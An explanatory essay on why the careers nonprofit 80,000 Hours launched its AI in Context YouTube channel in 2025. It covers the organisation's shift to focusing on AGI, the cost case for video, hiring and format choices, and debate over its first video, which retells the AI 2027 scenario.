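# Why 80,000 Hours launched the AI in Context YouTube channel in 2025

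## 80,000 Hours and its 2025 decision to focus on AGI

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives free careers advice, launched the YouTube channel AI in Context on 9 July 2025 because its staff thought that extremely capable AI might arrive within a few years and that too few people were working on the dangers. It had formed a video team after deciding in mid-2024 to start making video, a format that was gaining on text. Its decision in March 2025 to concentrate on AI largely settled what that team would make videos about.

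80,000 Hours is named after the number of hours in a working life, counted as 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. It traces its start to a lecture in February 2011, when two Oxford students, Benjamin Todd and Will MacAskill, presented their early ideas on choosing a career that does good. Several people in the audience changed their plans. The project grew into a website of career guides and articles on global problems, a podcast of long interviews, a job board and a one-on-one advice service. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic foundation, provides most of its funding. 80,000 Hours is part of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources, and to act on the answer.

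80,000 Hours already had a large audience before it launched the channel. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, it reported 6.6 million website visits in 2024, about 560,000 newsletter subscribers at the end of that year and about 99,000 podcast subscribers. Visits and subscriptions are loose measures, since one person can visit many times and a subscriber may never open an email. The organisation therefore also tracks engagement hours, the time people spend reading, listening to or watching its content, which totalled about 579,000 in 2024. The podcast accounted for about 375,000 of those hours and the website for about 157,000, so the audience was mainly listeners and readers. Its target audience was people aged 18 to 45 in English-speaking countries who had some freedom to choose their work and liked an analytical approach to doing good.

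### The argument of March 2025

On 20 March 2025, chief executive Niel Bowerman announced on the EA Forum that 80,000 Hours would put its proactive effort into helping the transition to AGI go well (Bowerman, 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Staff also use the term transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did.

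80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the top problem since 2016, but some of its programmes had put much more effort into it than others. Its advisers already favoured people who wanted to work on AI risk, while the podcast covered a wide range of topics. Luisa Rodriguez, one of the podcast's hosts, commented on the post that only around 12 of the 38 main-feed episodes in 2024 had focused on AI, and that this did not match the urgency the team felt.

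Bowerman gave three premises: AGI by 2030 is plausible, there is a window in which people can influence it before laws and norms are settled, and 80,000 Hours can help more people use that window. The argument depends on all three. A short timeline would give a careers organisation no reason to change course if nobody could affect the outcome, or if the organisation could not help people do so.

Bowerman called AGI by 2030 "plausible" but far from guaranteed, and described the whole strategy as a bet that might not pay off. Someone who thinks AGI by 2030 is unlikely could still accept the argument, provided the chance is not tiny and the stakes are very high.

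Those premises alone support doing more about AI, but not doing less about everything else. For that, Bowerman argued that 80,000 Hours did not have enough writers and researchers to cover AI safety well, so each article on another subject took the place of one on AI.

For the date, Bowerman cited a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus, work by the research group Epoch AI on the limits to scaling up AI, the views of insiders at AI companies and a review of the arguments by another group, Convergence Analysis. A commenter, David Mathers, objected that an AI could satisfy the Metaculus question by passing tests of coding and general knowledge, imitating a person and assembling a complicated model car, without showing that it could replace an office worker on a job lasting weeks. Bowerman agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy and said he had included it to show how far forecasts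 had moved. His colleague Cody Fenwick said the Metaculus date was around 2056 to 2058 in March 2022 and 2030 three years later. Bowerman said the organisation internally used a definition of AGI from researchers at Google DeepMind, who describe it as a system that performs as well as at least half of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

The claim about the window got one sentence and no evidence, which is a gap. It is probably the premise most relevant to a YouTube channel, because laws and norms depend partly on what people outside the field believe.

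80,000 Hours therefore set four goals for 2025: to deepen its own understanding of AI risk, communicate why and how people can help, connect its users with useful jobs, and build a faster internal culture. As part of the communication goal, Bowerman wanted the podcast and the video programme to contribute to public discussion of AI, help people understand the main debates and clear up misconceptions. The post doesn't mention a channel, a target audience or any numbers for video. On 4 April he added that the video programme, which Chana Messinger had been running since February, was still working out its strategy and would generally focus on making AGI go well.

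The two versions of 80,000 Hours' announcement, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, now give different dates for when AGI is plausible. Staff changed the version on the organisation's site from "by 2030" to "within the next decade", but the forum post still had the original date as late as October 2026. The site version still read "by 2030" in December 2025, and a footnote now dates that wording "through January 2026", so both versions gave 2030 when the channel launched. According to the footnote, staff still consider AGI by 2030 plausible but now think it more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, and they give neither period a probability above 50%.

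The edit came while expectations of AGI were shifting. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes how forecast dates moved later during 2025, then earlier again from December, when programmers found that new AI agents could handle substantial projects alone. Forecasts in late 2026 remain far apart. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares the investor Nathan Benaich's prediction of AGI in 2027, which doesn't define the term, with a Forecasting Research Institute panel's median of 2050. The panel used a much stricter test, which requires AI to beat experts in the top tenth at 90% of non-physical tasks for at most five times the human cost. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked his March 2025 case for AGI by 2030 and found that he had underestimated the pace. This makes the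 modest claim that 2030 is plausible look stronger than it did when 80,000 Hours adopted it.

### What changed in practice

The decision changed 80,000 Hours' articles most. The organisation said that for the foreseeable future it would probably publish nothing new on topics unrelated to making AGI go well. It kept old articles online but promoted them less. It judged new work by how much it would help AI go better, which left room for subjects beyond AI itself, such as biosecurity, where AI raises the risk. By mid-2025 the web team had added an AI section and published profiles of AI-enabled power grabs, catastrophic misuse of AI and gradual disempowerment, the worry that people could slowly lose control of their future.

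Bowerman said that about 40% of the podcast's main-feed content over the previous two years had focused on AI, and that he expected about 80% to do so from then on.

The job board changed less at first. It kept listing jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, though with a higher bar and more reliance on outside evaluators such as GiveWell, which assesses charities. It could do this because listing one more job takes little time away from finding AI jobs, whereas an article takes up a writer's time. This arrangement lasted a little over a year. In 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (July 2026), Conor Barnes, who manages the board, explained why he had stopped posting mid-career and senior roles in those three areas. He kept the junior ones, mainly as places to build skills that people could later bring to AI. Barnes also reported that roughly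 88% of the board's users since the 2025 shift had clicked only or mostly on roles relevant to transformative AI. This is weaker evidence about the original audience than it looks, because 80,000 Hours had spent that year displaying AI roles more prominently on the board.

Much stayed the same. Advisers still talked to people interested in other problems, though with a higher bar for them. New visitors to the site still landed on the general career guide, which teaches readers to compare problems for themselves, but the edition that Penguin Random House scheduled for May 2026 has two new chapters on AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025. 80,000 Hours (2026) still describes itself as cause-neutral in its current strategy, meaning that it would change its focus if it stopped believing that advanced AI was the most pressing problem.

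### The objection, and the audiences not yet reached

Many people on the forum welcomed the decision. In the comment with the most votes, a user called Rockwell found the new direction valuable and even exciting, but lamented that the old 80,000 Hours would not continue alongside it. Rockwell argued that smaller projects could not quickly replace its thirteen years of refinement, high place in search results and trust within the community. Rockwell would have kept a lean version of the broad careers service under the old name and launched the AGI work as a spinout or sister organisation.

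The 2024 EA Survey gave grounds for this worry, as 59% of respondents named 80,000 Hours as important for their getting involved in effective altruism, more than named any other factor. An organiser at the University of Chicago expected to stop sending students there for advice. In a separate forum post, *The recent pivot by 80 000 hours to focus on AI*, a student, BiologyTranslated (2025), objected that the change had come without warning or consultation, and that advance notice would have let other organisations prepare to fill the gap. One commenter there defended the announcement as honest, because 80,000 Hours had been steering people towards AI for years and now said so openly.

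Romain Barbe, who had translated the career guide into French, raised the version of the complaint that seems hardest to answer. Barbe first found effective altruism while searching for ways to do good through work, and was fairly sure that he would have skipped a site about AI. Instead he read on, came to regard existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential) as a top priority, and gave the largest share of his donations the previous year to AI. If many people take that route, a broad site helps the AI cause, and 80,000 Hours could lose some of the people it wants by narrowing its focus.

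Fenwick answered Rockwell the next morning. He wrote that staff had considered a separate AI website and might still build one, but first had to decide what to do with their existing people, programmes and website. He said the existing website did not convey how urgent staff thought AI was, and they wanted to be honest with its readers. He expected the old material to remain useful to people who doubted that AI would matter much. Arden Koehler, who led the web programme, told another commenter that setting up a new organisation would take a lot of time when the shift felt urgent, and that a new site would have to build an audience from nothing. Fenwick later added that 80,000 Hours had no self-contained non-AI part to spin off.

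These replies explain why staff could not leave the old site as it was. They answer Barbe less well, because someone can agree with 80,000 Hours about AI and still want a broad entrance. A commenter named Jason framed the trade-off more usefully by asking whether another organisation could sooner fill the gap in AI careers advice or the one in general careers advice. Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers already offered advice outside AI, which favours the decision. But the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, who wanted general careers resources to exist, said his organisation was not the right home for them at that point, which counts against it.

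Rockwell had also asked for the AI work to have a distinct name. The careers site kept its old name, but less than four months later the videos got their own, AI in Context. There is little reason to think this was a concession to Rockwell, since the staff who discussed separate branding in the thread were talking about websites.

The replies are most relevant to the channel in their discussion of audience. Fenwick accepted that a narrower focus might lose some of the traditional audience, and that this could even reduce the organisation's effect on AI. He weighed this against the risk of "missing out on other audiences we previously haven't reached". Koehler hoped to appeal to older people whom the earlier messaging had not drawn in, and to people who respond to urgency. She acknowledged that the total audience might well shrink, but thought the change was still worthwhile because careers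 differ so much in how much good they do.

Neither of them offered figures, and in March 2025 this was more a hope than a finding. It also left a practical problem, because the website and the podcast had built their audience among young, analytically minded people looking for career advice, and changing the subject of the articles would not by itself reach anyone else. A new YouTube channel had no traditional audience to lose, though it would have to find its viewers from scratch.

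## The case for making videos

80,000 Hours decided to make videos well before it announced the strategic shift. In its review, 80,000 Hours dates the decision to mid-2024 and gives two reasons: the marketing team's earlier videos had gone well, and people were increasingly choosing video over text. It lists its advert for a head of video under July 2024, about eight months before Bowerman's announcement. On 8 August, the head of marketing, Bella Forristal, and a colleague, Huon Porteous, took questions about four open roles in *AMA about roles at 80,000 Hours* (2024). They noted that one of the teams didn't exist yet. This must have been the video team, since the other roles were in marketing and advising.

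In that advert, staff said they wanted videos on topics that would help people find more impactful careers. AI came up once, among examples that also included nuclear close calls and government bioweapons programmes. A year later, staff wrote in 80,000 Hours' *Expression of interest* (2025), a call for freelance video workers, that they wanted the programme to be a huge part of how the organisation explained why and how people can help with the transition to transformative AI. The strategic shift can't be the reason 80,000 Hours set up a video team, and the team would probably have covered AI even without it, since AI was already the organisation's top-ranked problem in 2024.

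### The two videos of March 2024

The earlier videos were two explainers of about ten minutes each, *Could AI wipe out humanity?* and *The next Black Death (or worse)*. Forristal (2024) presented them on the EA Forum on 21 March in *Videos on the world's most pressing problems, by 80,000 Hours*. Phoebe Brooks, the writer and director, came up with the concepts, adapted the scripts from articles on the website, revised them with staff and outside experts, and hired and managed the production contractors. Luisa Rodriguez, the podcast host, narrated. For the AI video, the crew filmed a tiny "circuitboard city" through macro lenses to make it look big.

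Forristal thought that many people who would value the organisation's research found long articles hard going, and that video could be more accessible and more fun. The post names four core audiences:

- people who had never heard of these problems
- people who had heard that the problems might be important but hadn't made time for a long essay
- people who knew a lot about the problems but didn't know 80,000 Hours
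- people who knew a lot about them and wanted something short, for instance to send to a newcomer

That covers nearly anyone who might watch, which makes it hard to judge whether the videos found the right people.

At that point Forristal was unsure whether to make more. Forristal thought it "somewhat likely" that 80,000 Hours would eventually produce videos regularly, but didn't know whether this was the right time, or whether short vertical clips for TikTok might be better than ten-minute explainers. By July staff had decided the time was right and were looking for someone to run a programme. They left the choice of format to whoever they hired.

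### What an hour of video cost

The most concrete argument was Forristal's estimate that videos were about 100 times cheaper than articles to promote to new audiences, per extra hour of engagement. According to a footnote, the advantage shrank to about 10 times when production costs were included.

The two ratios differ because only the ratio of 10 includes the cost of making the video, spread over all the hours people spent watching it. The ratio of 100 compares the cost of advertising a finished video to more people with the cost of promoting an article. Both ratios count only promotion costs for the articles, because the articles already existed.

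If an extra hour of reading costs $100 in ads, an extra hour of viewing costs $1, and the average hour of viewing costs $10 with production included. On these rounded figures, production accounts for $9 of that $10, so about nine-tenths of the money went into making the videos and the rest into promoting them. The average would fall as more people watched, because the production cost stays the same.

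Leaving out the cost of writing articles is fair if the choice is between promoting an old article and filming a new video. But a new article would also take staff time, so the omission understates video's advantage over new articles. The bigger uncertainty is whether an hour of watching does as much good as an hour of reading. If it does less than a tenth as much, the advantage disappears, and in 2024 Forristal offered no evidence either way.

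### The argument in the advert

80,000 Hours' *Open position* advert for a head of video made a more general case. It started with the fact that people could get the organisation's research as articles, a free paperback, a podcast or a newsletter, but had relatively little to watch. This was a reason to make videos only if people wanted to watch them.

80,000 Hours staff wrote that people were spending more and more of their time online watching video, and that video was the main way many in the target audience learned about topics that mattered to them. The advert describes that audience as talented, ambitious and altruistic people aged 18 to 30. The claim is plausible for that age group, and the case for making videos depends on it more than on anything else, but staff gave no figures for it. The claim also doesn't establish whether people who learn about a topic from YouTube would let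 a video influence their choice of career.

Forristal later extended this argument to effective altruism as a whole. The movement's ideas and culture took shape in the early 2010s, and Forristal thought it had underreacted to how much people's consumption of online content had changed since then, and was trying to win an "attention arms race" without competing.

Others on the forum disagreed. One commenter thought that effective altruism attracts people who dislike heavy marketing, and that a louder style might drive them away. Another mentioned the fidelity model, which holds that ideas should spread through channels that keep their detail intact. In *All of Bella's Comments + Replies*, a commenter excited about videos answered that they can be light and funny and still get the ideas across. That seems right for some ideas, but it depends heavily on the script, and a ten-minute video has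 to leave out most of a long article.

The advert also cited the podcast as a precedent. 80,000 Hours started it in 2017, and by 2024 it had more than 100,000 listeners, who often called it one of the best ways they knew to learn about pressing problems. Staff hoped that video could do as well or reach even more people. The podcast's listening hours nearly tripled between 2020 and 2024, which is decent evidence that 80,000 Hours could learn a new medium, but weaker evidence that it would succeed on YouTube, where a video competes with everything else on the site. The podcast also took seven years to reach that size, a long time for an organisation that would soon be planning around the possibility of AGI by 2030.

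Finally, staff had found from the two videos that they could get an hour of engagement for $0.40 with targeted advertising, and that viewers watched nearly 60% of a video on average. These were the only numbers in the advert that came from the organisation's own videos, and they came from paid views. If the $0.40 and Forristal's ratios describe the same campaign, an extra hour of reading cost about $40 in ads, and an hour of video cost about $4 including production.

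### Whether paid views meant much

A forum commenter called Sasha had raised this problem in March. The AI video had 1.1 million views but only 500 likes and 50 comments, which looked suspicious to an ordinary viewer. Sasha suggested relying more on viewers who arrive without ads. Another commenter called the ratio the most unbalanced they had seen.

Forristal agreed that organic growth would bring more likes and comments and make the videos more credible. But far fewer people would have seen the videos without ads, and those who did see them seemed to be paying attention. The average viewer of the AI video watched 58.7% of it, and a quarter watched the whole thing. Forristal had no internal benchmark for videos of that length, but a quick search suggested that 50% or more was good.

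Forristal also pointed out that organic growth on YouTube is hard to predict, favours popular and exciting topics, and works best with very regular uploads, which the team wasn't ready to commit to. These limits apply to any channel that depends on YouTube's recommendations, so in March 2024 the argument for paid promotion was also a reason to hold off on starting a channel.

A third commenter asked whether the 58.7% covered only organic viewers, and guessed that the figure for paid views was more like 5%. Forristal replied that, as far as the team could tell, the 58.7% included views from all the ads on YouTube, where most of the ads ran. People on other ad platforms had watched a much smaller share.

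This was a reasonable answer, because someone who sees a video as an ad has little reason to leave a like, so the time they spend watching is a better measure of interest. But the figure later became doubtful. In December 2025, 21 months after Forristal's post, Chana Messinger reported in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* that viewers watched an average of 23.3% of the AI video and 34.8% of the one on pandemics.

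Messinger gave the lower numbers in passing, as a comparison for the new channel's videos, and did not mention the earlier ones. The discrepancy is unexplained. A difference between paid and organic views might account for it, but neither Messinger nor Forristal broke the figures down that way, and Forristal had said that the 58.7% already included most of the ads. Messinger warned that a language model had drafted parts of the retrospective and that some mistakes might remain, but did not link this to any particular number.

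The lower share weakens the reply to Sasha more than it weakens the cost argument. If it were right for the same views, an hour of viewing would have cost about $1 instead of $0.40, and video's overall advantage over articles would fall from about 10 times to about 4. Video would still be cheaper, but viewers would have watched an average of just over two minutes out of ten, which is much weaker evidence that the ads had found interested people.

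### Evidence that arrived after the decision

The podcast soon gave staff a better test of video when its team moved to a video-first strategy in late 2024, filming interviews that had mostly gone out as audio. 80,000 Hours reported that engagement with the podcast grew by 22% from 2023 to 2024, and credited the video releases because listening on Spotify and Apple had stayed mostly flat. That explanation is consistent with the 2024 figures, in which YouTube accounted for roughly 75,000 hours of engagement, or 20% of the total, while the total rose by about 69,000 hours.

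Growth then sped up. The podcast's monthly engagement beat its previous record by 43% in March 2025 and beat the March record by 59% in June, when YouTube accounted for 64% of the time people spent with the podcast.

This made it much easier to believe that people would watch 80,000 Hours on YouTube. It is less clear how far the result applies to scripted explainers, which differ from long interviews with experts. The 2025 growth also came as the podcast was turning towards AI, so the change of format can't explain all of it. Staff also thought the growth on YouTube might be less exciting than the same growth elsewhere, because the audience there may be less engaged.

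When 80,000 Hours decided to make videos, it still planned to expand its advertising, and its view of ads changed only later. That same month, it advertised for a head of marketing with a yearly budget of $3 million to scale up its best-performing channels, which were social media ads and sponsorships of large YouTube creators (*Open position*, 2024). Staff imagined that a successful team might spend more than $5 million over the next couple of years.

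By mid-2025, 80,000 Hours had spent $4.8 million on such ads and sponsorships over two and a half years. The results had on average met or exceeded its expectations. But an impact analysis in the second quarter of 2025 suggested that the ads weren't attracting especially promising users as cheaply as staff would have liked. They decided to cut marketing spending from about $3 million a year to about $1 million and to put more into organic content, "with an initial focus on video". The review doesn't give the figures behind the analysis.

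The analysis came too late to explain the founding decision. 80,000 Hours had chosen to make videos almost a year earlier, and Messinger's team was already at work. At most, the analysis gave staff another reason to back the channel. It may have done so only indirectly, since the marketing team's immediate plans were to help the podcast and web teams grow and to reach Chinese students in English-speaking countries.

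The analysis also weakens part of the original case, because the advert had used cheap, ad-driven viewing as evidence that video was worth doing. If ads tend to bring in less promising people, an hour of viewing at $0.40 is worth less than it seemed in 2024. The argument for videos that people find and choose for themselves still stands, but the two explainers had hardly tested it.

Forristal later gave three reasons why 80,000 Hours didn't invest more in digital marketing. One, which matched the analysis, was that such marketing seemed less likely than other channels to find the people who would most value the organisation's advice. Another was a lack of staff to plan and run campaigns, after hundreds of hours of recruiting in 2024 had failed to produce a hire. The third, which also applies to video, was that people can take years to change careers, so it is hard to tell whether a campaign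 has worked.

The turn away from paid marketing also didn't last. In the second half of 2025, 80,000 Hours did less to win newsletter subscribers, and it named this as the main cause of slower subscriber growth and a fall in website visits. But by early 2026 it had formalised a small team for paid marketing and design. That May, it advertised for a marketer with a yearly budget of around $2 million, again for digital ads and YouTube sponsorships, and said it aimed "to scale quickly over the next few years" (*Open position*, 2026).

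## Hiring a team and settling on a channel

In July 2024, 80,000 Hours advertised for a head of video to set the strategy, recruit and manage a team, and find out whether the videos were having any effect. It told applicants that what the videos looked like and how they were made "would be up to you".

80,000 Hours set a deadline of 25 August, preferred someone in London, and suggested a salary of about £80,000 for a skilled applicant with five years of relevant experience, not necessarily in video. The advert's first requirement was a strong interest in effective altruism, in longtermism (the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority) or in having a big positive impact. Video experience was lower down, among the traits applicants would "ideally" have. In the forum version, *80,000 Hours is hiring a Head of Video!*, staff wrote that video experience wasn't required,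 but that the person had to be capable of getting obsessed with making online video.

Staff also hoped the new head would enjoy big strategic questions, including whether to shut down the programme they were hired to run. They seem to have prioritised judgement over video-making skills, assuming the head could learn those skills or hire people who had them. This was reasonable for an organisation that didn't yet know what it wanted to make, but it meant the format would depend heavily on whom the new head worked with.

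### Four possible programmes

To show how open the brief was, staff sketched four programmes that the head might be running two years later:

- A single host makes 15-minute vlogs for YouTube about working out their own career, and builds a loyal following.
- The team posts 30 clips a month, each under a minute long, to TikTok, Instagram Reels and YouTube Shorts. Most get few views, but a handful reach tens of millions.
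- The team adapts the best articles on the website, beginning with its profiles of global problems, and pays to promote the results. This was the closest to the two videos of March 2024.
- The team occasionally releases a 90-minute video essay on one aspect of a global problem, for a small audience that admires the research.

None of these was a channel only about AI. The only AI topic in the sketches was a possible video essay, from the perspective of someone sceptical of AI's capabilities, on the alignment problem (the difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend).

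Only the article adaptations relied on paid promotion. The other programmes depended on viewers finding the videos themselves or through YouTube and TikTok recommendations, so staff were already open to a channel that grew without advertising.

In that August's question-and-answer thread, Forristal and colleagues mostly answered practical questions about the job. A wheelchair user living in the Cotswolds asked how much time the head of video would have to spend in London. Forristal replied that there was no hard requirement, but 80,000 Hours preferred London so that new staff could absorb the organisation's culture and add to it. The head would also have to arrange filming somewhere, and would probably want to be present for some of it. Another applicant asked whether the job title was negotiable and was told that it was, within limits, because 80,000 Hours keeps "head of" for people who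 lead programmes.

To show what the process might involve, Forristal described the previous hiring round, in which candidates answered three substantive questions, did a paid four-hour work test, had an interview of up to an hour and finally spent three days on an in-person trial. Forristal hoped to make offers by mid to late September. Forristal told someone worried about having no background in effective altruism (EA) that it would be a mistake to hire only people who had held recognisably EA jobs, though knowing how the movement builds its community would help.

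### A head of video, a host and a call for clips

Chana Messinger started in February 2025, about five months after Forristal had hoped to make an offer. Her listed career includes no video work. According to 80,000 Hours' *Meet the team*, she studied mathematics and quantitative social science, taught maths at a high school, and then worked on the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism.

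Aric Floyd, who joined later in 2025 and became the host, had worked as a film and television actor in Los Angeles while on what the staff page calls "perpetual leave" from a physics degree at Stanford. An actor suited the plan, which 80,000 Hours describes as making "personality-driven" videos about AI risks and related topics for YouTube, shortform platforms or both. After the launch, staff still hadn't decided whether Floyd would be the only long-term host or how often to release videos.

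The plan had moved on by the next call for staff. On 15 April 2025, less than four weeks after Bowerman announced the strategic shift, Messinger advertised on the EA Forum for contractors to edit shortform videos, "even if you haven't edited before". 80,000 Hours offered about $50 an hour to a skilled editor with five years of experience. It wanted people who could work at least ten hours a week and return a draft within 24 to 48 hours, and said it might take on several. The team wanted to move fast, make many videos and see what worked.

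By this point, 80,000 Hours had decided that the editors would work on videos about transformative AI and its risks. It wanted the videos to change the public conversation because it thought far too few people were talking about the subject. The format was close to the rough plan from 2024 for 30 clips a month, but that plan was for mostly entertaining clips about any of the world's most pressing problems. The preferred location had also changed from London to Berkeley, California.

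Starting with clips made sense for a team that was still looking for a style, because each one takes few resources to make and viewers respond quickly. 80,000 Hours also had some practice, as its marketing team had produced nearly 200 shortform videos since the start of 2023.

### From clips to cinematic longform

The team turned to longform soon after advertising for shortform editors. Messinger says the first long video, about the AI 2027 scenario, took roughly nine weeks to produce. Since the launch was on 9 July, work must have begun in early May, about three weeks after the call for editors. Three weeks is too short for a proper trial of clips, so the failure of clips was probably not the reason the team chose longform. The team also kept making clips. The channel launched with TikTok and Instagram accounts and a plan to mix the two lengths, and Messinger was still experimenting with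 clips of her own.

A more likely explanation is that AI 2027, published that April, gave the team a story too long to tell in a minute. By December, Messinger was describing the whole programme as longform.

The look of the video was less deliberate. The team had expected to make something like the explainers of the news site Vox, one of the models for the article adaptations in the 2024 advert. The result was much more cinematic, which Messinger later called "kind of a lucky accident". She gave much of the credit to Phoebe Brooks, the video's project manager, producer and editor, who came from film, and to Floyd's background as an actor.

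Brooks, who had made the two March 2024 videos, directed short films, music videos and commercials before joining the staff. The team rented studio space for the new channel, hired a professional crew for camera, lighting and sound, and shot on cinema cameras.

Nobody had planned the cinematic style, so "accident" is a fair word for it. But it isn't very surprising, since 80,000 Hours had already seen what Brooks could do and Messinger was working with a filmmaker and an actor. The people involved seem to have shaped the format at least as much as any strategy did. The channel ended up with a regular host, as in the vlog sketch, and some of the depth of the video essays. Its first video ran 34 minutes.

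This format was slow to produce. The second video took about 11 weeks, and Messinger estimated that each of the two used around 450 hours of staff time. Outlining and scripting took three to four weeks, the main shoot about three days, and editing four and a half weeks. A typical round of revisions drew more than 200 comments. The script was the biggest constraint. The team rewrote it until the last minute on both videos, which led to reshoots and extra voiceover.

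In *What's going on in video in AI Safety these days?* (2025), her list of people and groups working in the field, Messinger had already named scriptwriting as the bottleneck. When a reader asked whether the hard part was choosing the message or delivering it, she answered that it just takes a long time to write a full script the team is happy with, including the structure, main takeaways and a good emotional arc.

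The pace is awkward for an organisation that thinks AGI might arrive within a few years. In January 2026 a commenter called Stien, who works in animal advocacy, asked Messinger whether short timelines favoured many quick, cheap posts over polished videos. The team's job advert nine months earlier had described a similar approach. Messinger replied that the team had no strong view on timelines, but that she gave short ones enough weight to think that averaging more than three months per video would be bad. She wasn't sure whether to aim for something as fast as one a week. The team had tried a much longer writing period for its third video, which had already taken more than three months by then.

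### Hiring after the launch

After the July launch, 80,000 Hours needed to hire to keep up. In August 2025, it invited editors, scriptwriters, videographers and producers to register for contract work at rates they would propose. It asked for at least ten hours in most weeks and nearly full-time work around a shoot or launch. It also asked for an understanding of the AI in Context style, rather than the feel for shortform trends it had sought in April. For scriptwriters, a background in writing could be enough.

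That month, it also advertised for someone to handle the team's operations, at $68,000 to $105,000 a year, with a deadline of 1 September. 80,000 Hours' *Video Operations Associate/Specialist* lists duties ranging from managing inboxes and comparing production studios to researching which titles and openings work best for science channels. The job required no previous experience at the junior level.

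In September the team still had only two full-time members, Messinger and Floyd, and relied on contractors for the rest of the work. By early 2026, 80,000 Hours had hired two more people, adding capacity in production and editing. Its update on the team didn't name them, but they must be Brooks and Sage Bergerson, because 80,000 Hours listed only those two, Messinger and Floyd as full-time members that spring. Bergerson, who has a master's in machine learning and had been a data analyst in a neuroscience lab, became video operations associate, the junior version of the job advertised in August.

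The next round was part of a wider expansion. In May 2026, Koehler announced eight open positions across 80,000 Hours and described staff capacity as one of its biggest bottlenecks. In a reply below the post, staff said the organisation had probably taken its policy of hiring slowly too far, and that not growing sooner was likely a mistake. Three of the eight were on the video team, all to support Floyd. A senior operations job, for which Koehler had only invited expressions of interest, opened soon afterwards.

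| Role | Terms | Pay | Deadline in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational partner to Floyd | Full time, in Berkeley | $125,000–145,000 a year | 26 May, after an extension |
| Pair writer for Floyd | Contract, 3–4 hours a day for 3–4 weeks a quarter | $30–60 an hour | 25 May |
| Executive assistant to Floyd | Part-time contract | $40–80 an hour | 25 May |
| Senior video operations | Full time, Bay Area or London preferred, remote possible | $151,000–196,000 a year in the Bay Area, £93,000–120,997 in London, $109,000–150,000 remote | 15 June |

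One of the three support jobs, the operational partner, would combine the work of the other two, so 80,000 Hours expected to need those much less if it filled that post. All three would free more of Floyd's time for writing. 80,000 Hours' *Open Contracting Position on the Video Team* compared the pair writer's job to pair programming, in which two software engineers work on the same code together. The writer would sit with Floyd or join him on a call, redraft sections when he got stuck, and ask questions such as "Are you avoiding any part of the writing?"

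These adverts show how much the channel depended on one person, who was both its face and one of its main writers. It is a little odd that 80,000 Hours offered the assistant a higher hourly pay range than the writer, given that it called scripts the team's main bottleneck.

The senior operations job was broader: running shoots, hiring staff and contractors, coordinating launches, and bringing the videos to new audiences, for instance on the Chinese platforms Bilibili and WeChat. It also included "developing a vision for a second channel" based on the kind of content the team already made. In 2025, staff had suggested adding more channels, with different hosts or styles, and even making work for streaming services. The 2026 plan was more modest and still at an early stage, since 80,000 Hours had yet to hire the person who would develop the vision.

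80,000 Hours hasn't announced who, if anyone, got the 2026 jobs. Its staff page still lists only Messinger, Floyd, Brooks and Bergerson on the video team, which suggests that neither full-time post has brought in a new hire. The page doesn't cover contractors, so Floyd may have a pair writer or an assistant on contract. Brooks's title has changed from video production specialist to writer and creative producer, so he may be doing some of the extra writing.

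## The audience the channel was meant to reach, and what happened

By the time AI in Context launched in July 2025, 80,000 Hours had a much wider audience in mind than the altruistic 18- to 30-year-olds described in the 2024 advert. In the launch post, Messinger and Floyd gave no age range and didn't expect viewers to have any particular interest in doing good. They thought many "thoughtful, smart people" had been lightly following AI and weren't sure what to make of it. They wanted to show these people that ChatGPT was one point in a longer trend, and to offer a better way of thinking about AI than calling it all hype, worrying only about a few ethical issues, or arguing that companies should build it as fast as possible.

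The channel was meant to "inform, entertain, and energize" its viewers and help them think about what part they might play. In its review, 80,000 Hours listed three specific aims: to get people to change careers, to raise the standing of the relevant ideas, and to move viewers to act.

These aims don't all call for the same audience. For getting people to change careers, a few thousand viewers with the right skills could matter more than millions without them. Raising the status of an idea probably takes a large audience. Staff didn't rank the aims, and in September 2025 Messinger wrote that the team wasn't yet focusing heavily on reaching the right people. It was first finding out whether it could make good videos. The team therefore sought a wide audience partly by choice and partly because it had put off the harder decision of whom to reach.

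Most of the public hadn't followed the debates about AI, so a reader on the forum LessWrong asked how much background the team would assume and how "doom-y" it would sound.

### Why AI 2027 came first

The first video, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, retells AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI quickly becomes superintelligent, or far more capable than people. The scenario may end in human extinction or, in a better outcome, an unprecedented concentration of power.

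Messinger and Floyd chose it because a compelling story gives people a reason to watch even if they don't know or trust the people telling it. They thought a video on why AI might pose an existential risk would depend more on trust that viewers already had. They hoped viewers would come away believing that superintelligence is plausible, might arrive soon, might shape the coming decades, and isn't on track to go well.

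One EA Forum reader had the opposite intuition, arguing that an audience has to take more on trust in a story built on specific predictions than in an abstract model with stated assumptions and alternatives.

They seem to be talking about different kinds of trust. People need very little trust to sit through a good story, but quite a lot to accept it as a guide to the future. The viewing figures support Messinger and Floyd on the first point but can't settle the second, because someone can enjoy the whole video without believing any of it.

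A commenter on Messinger's December retrospective worried about viewers who did believe it. They argued that viewers might not realise how heavily the scenario's conclusions rest on its authors' guesses, and that the video wrongly implied that most AI experts shared its main assumptions. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of experts thought existing approaches were unlikely to scale to AGI. In a late-2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, researchers' median dates for AGI were 20 to 90 years later than the scenario's.

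The first survey is weaker evidence than it looks, since someone can doubt that scaling will be enough and still expect new methods to work soon. The second is more relevant to the video's dates. Both are now poor guides to when AGI will arrive, because progress since then has been faster than even Todd expected. But the complaint is about what experts thought when the video came out. If the video left viewers believing most experts agreed with the scenario, it misled them, even if the scenario turns out to be right.

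Another critic, Matt Reardon, objected mainly that the video didn't make an argument. That was a predictable drawback of choosing a story. According to Messinger, Reardon thought the second video did better.

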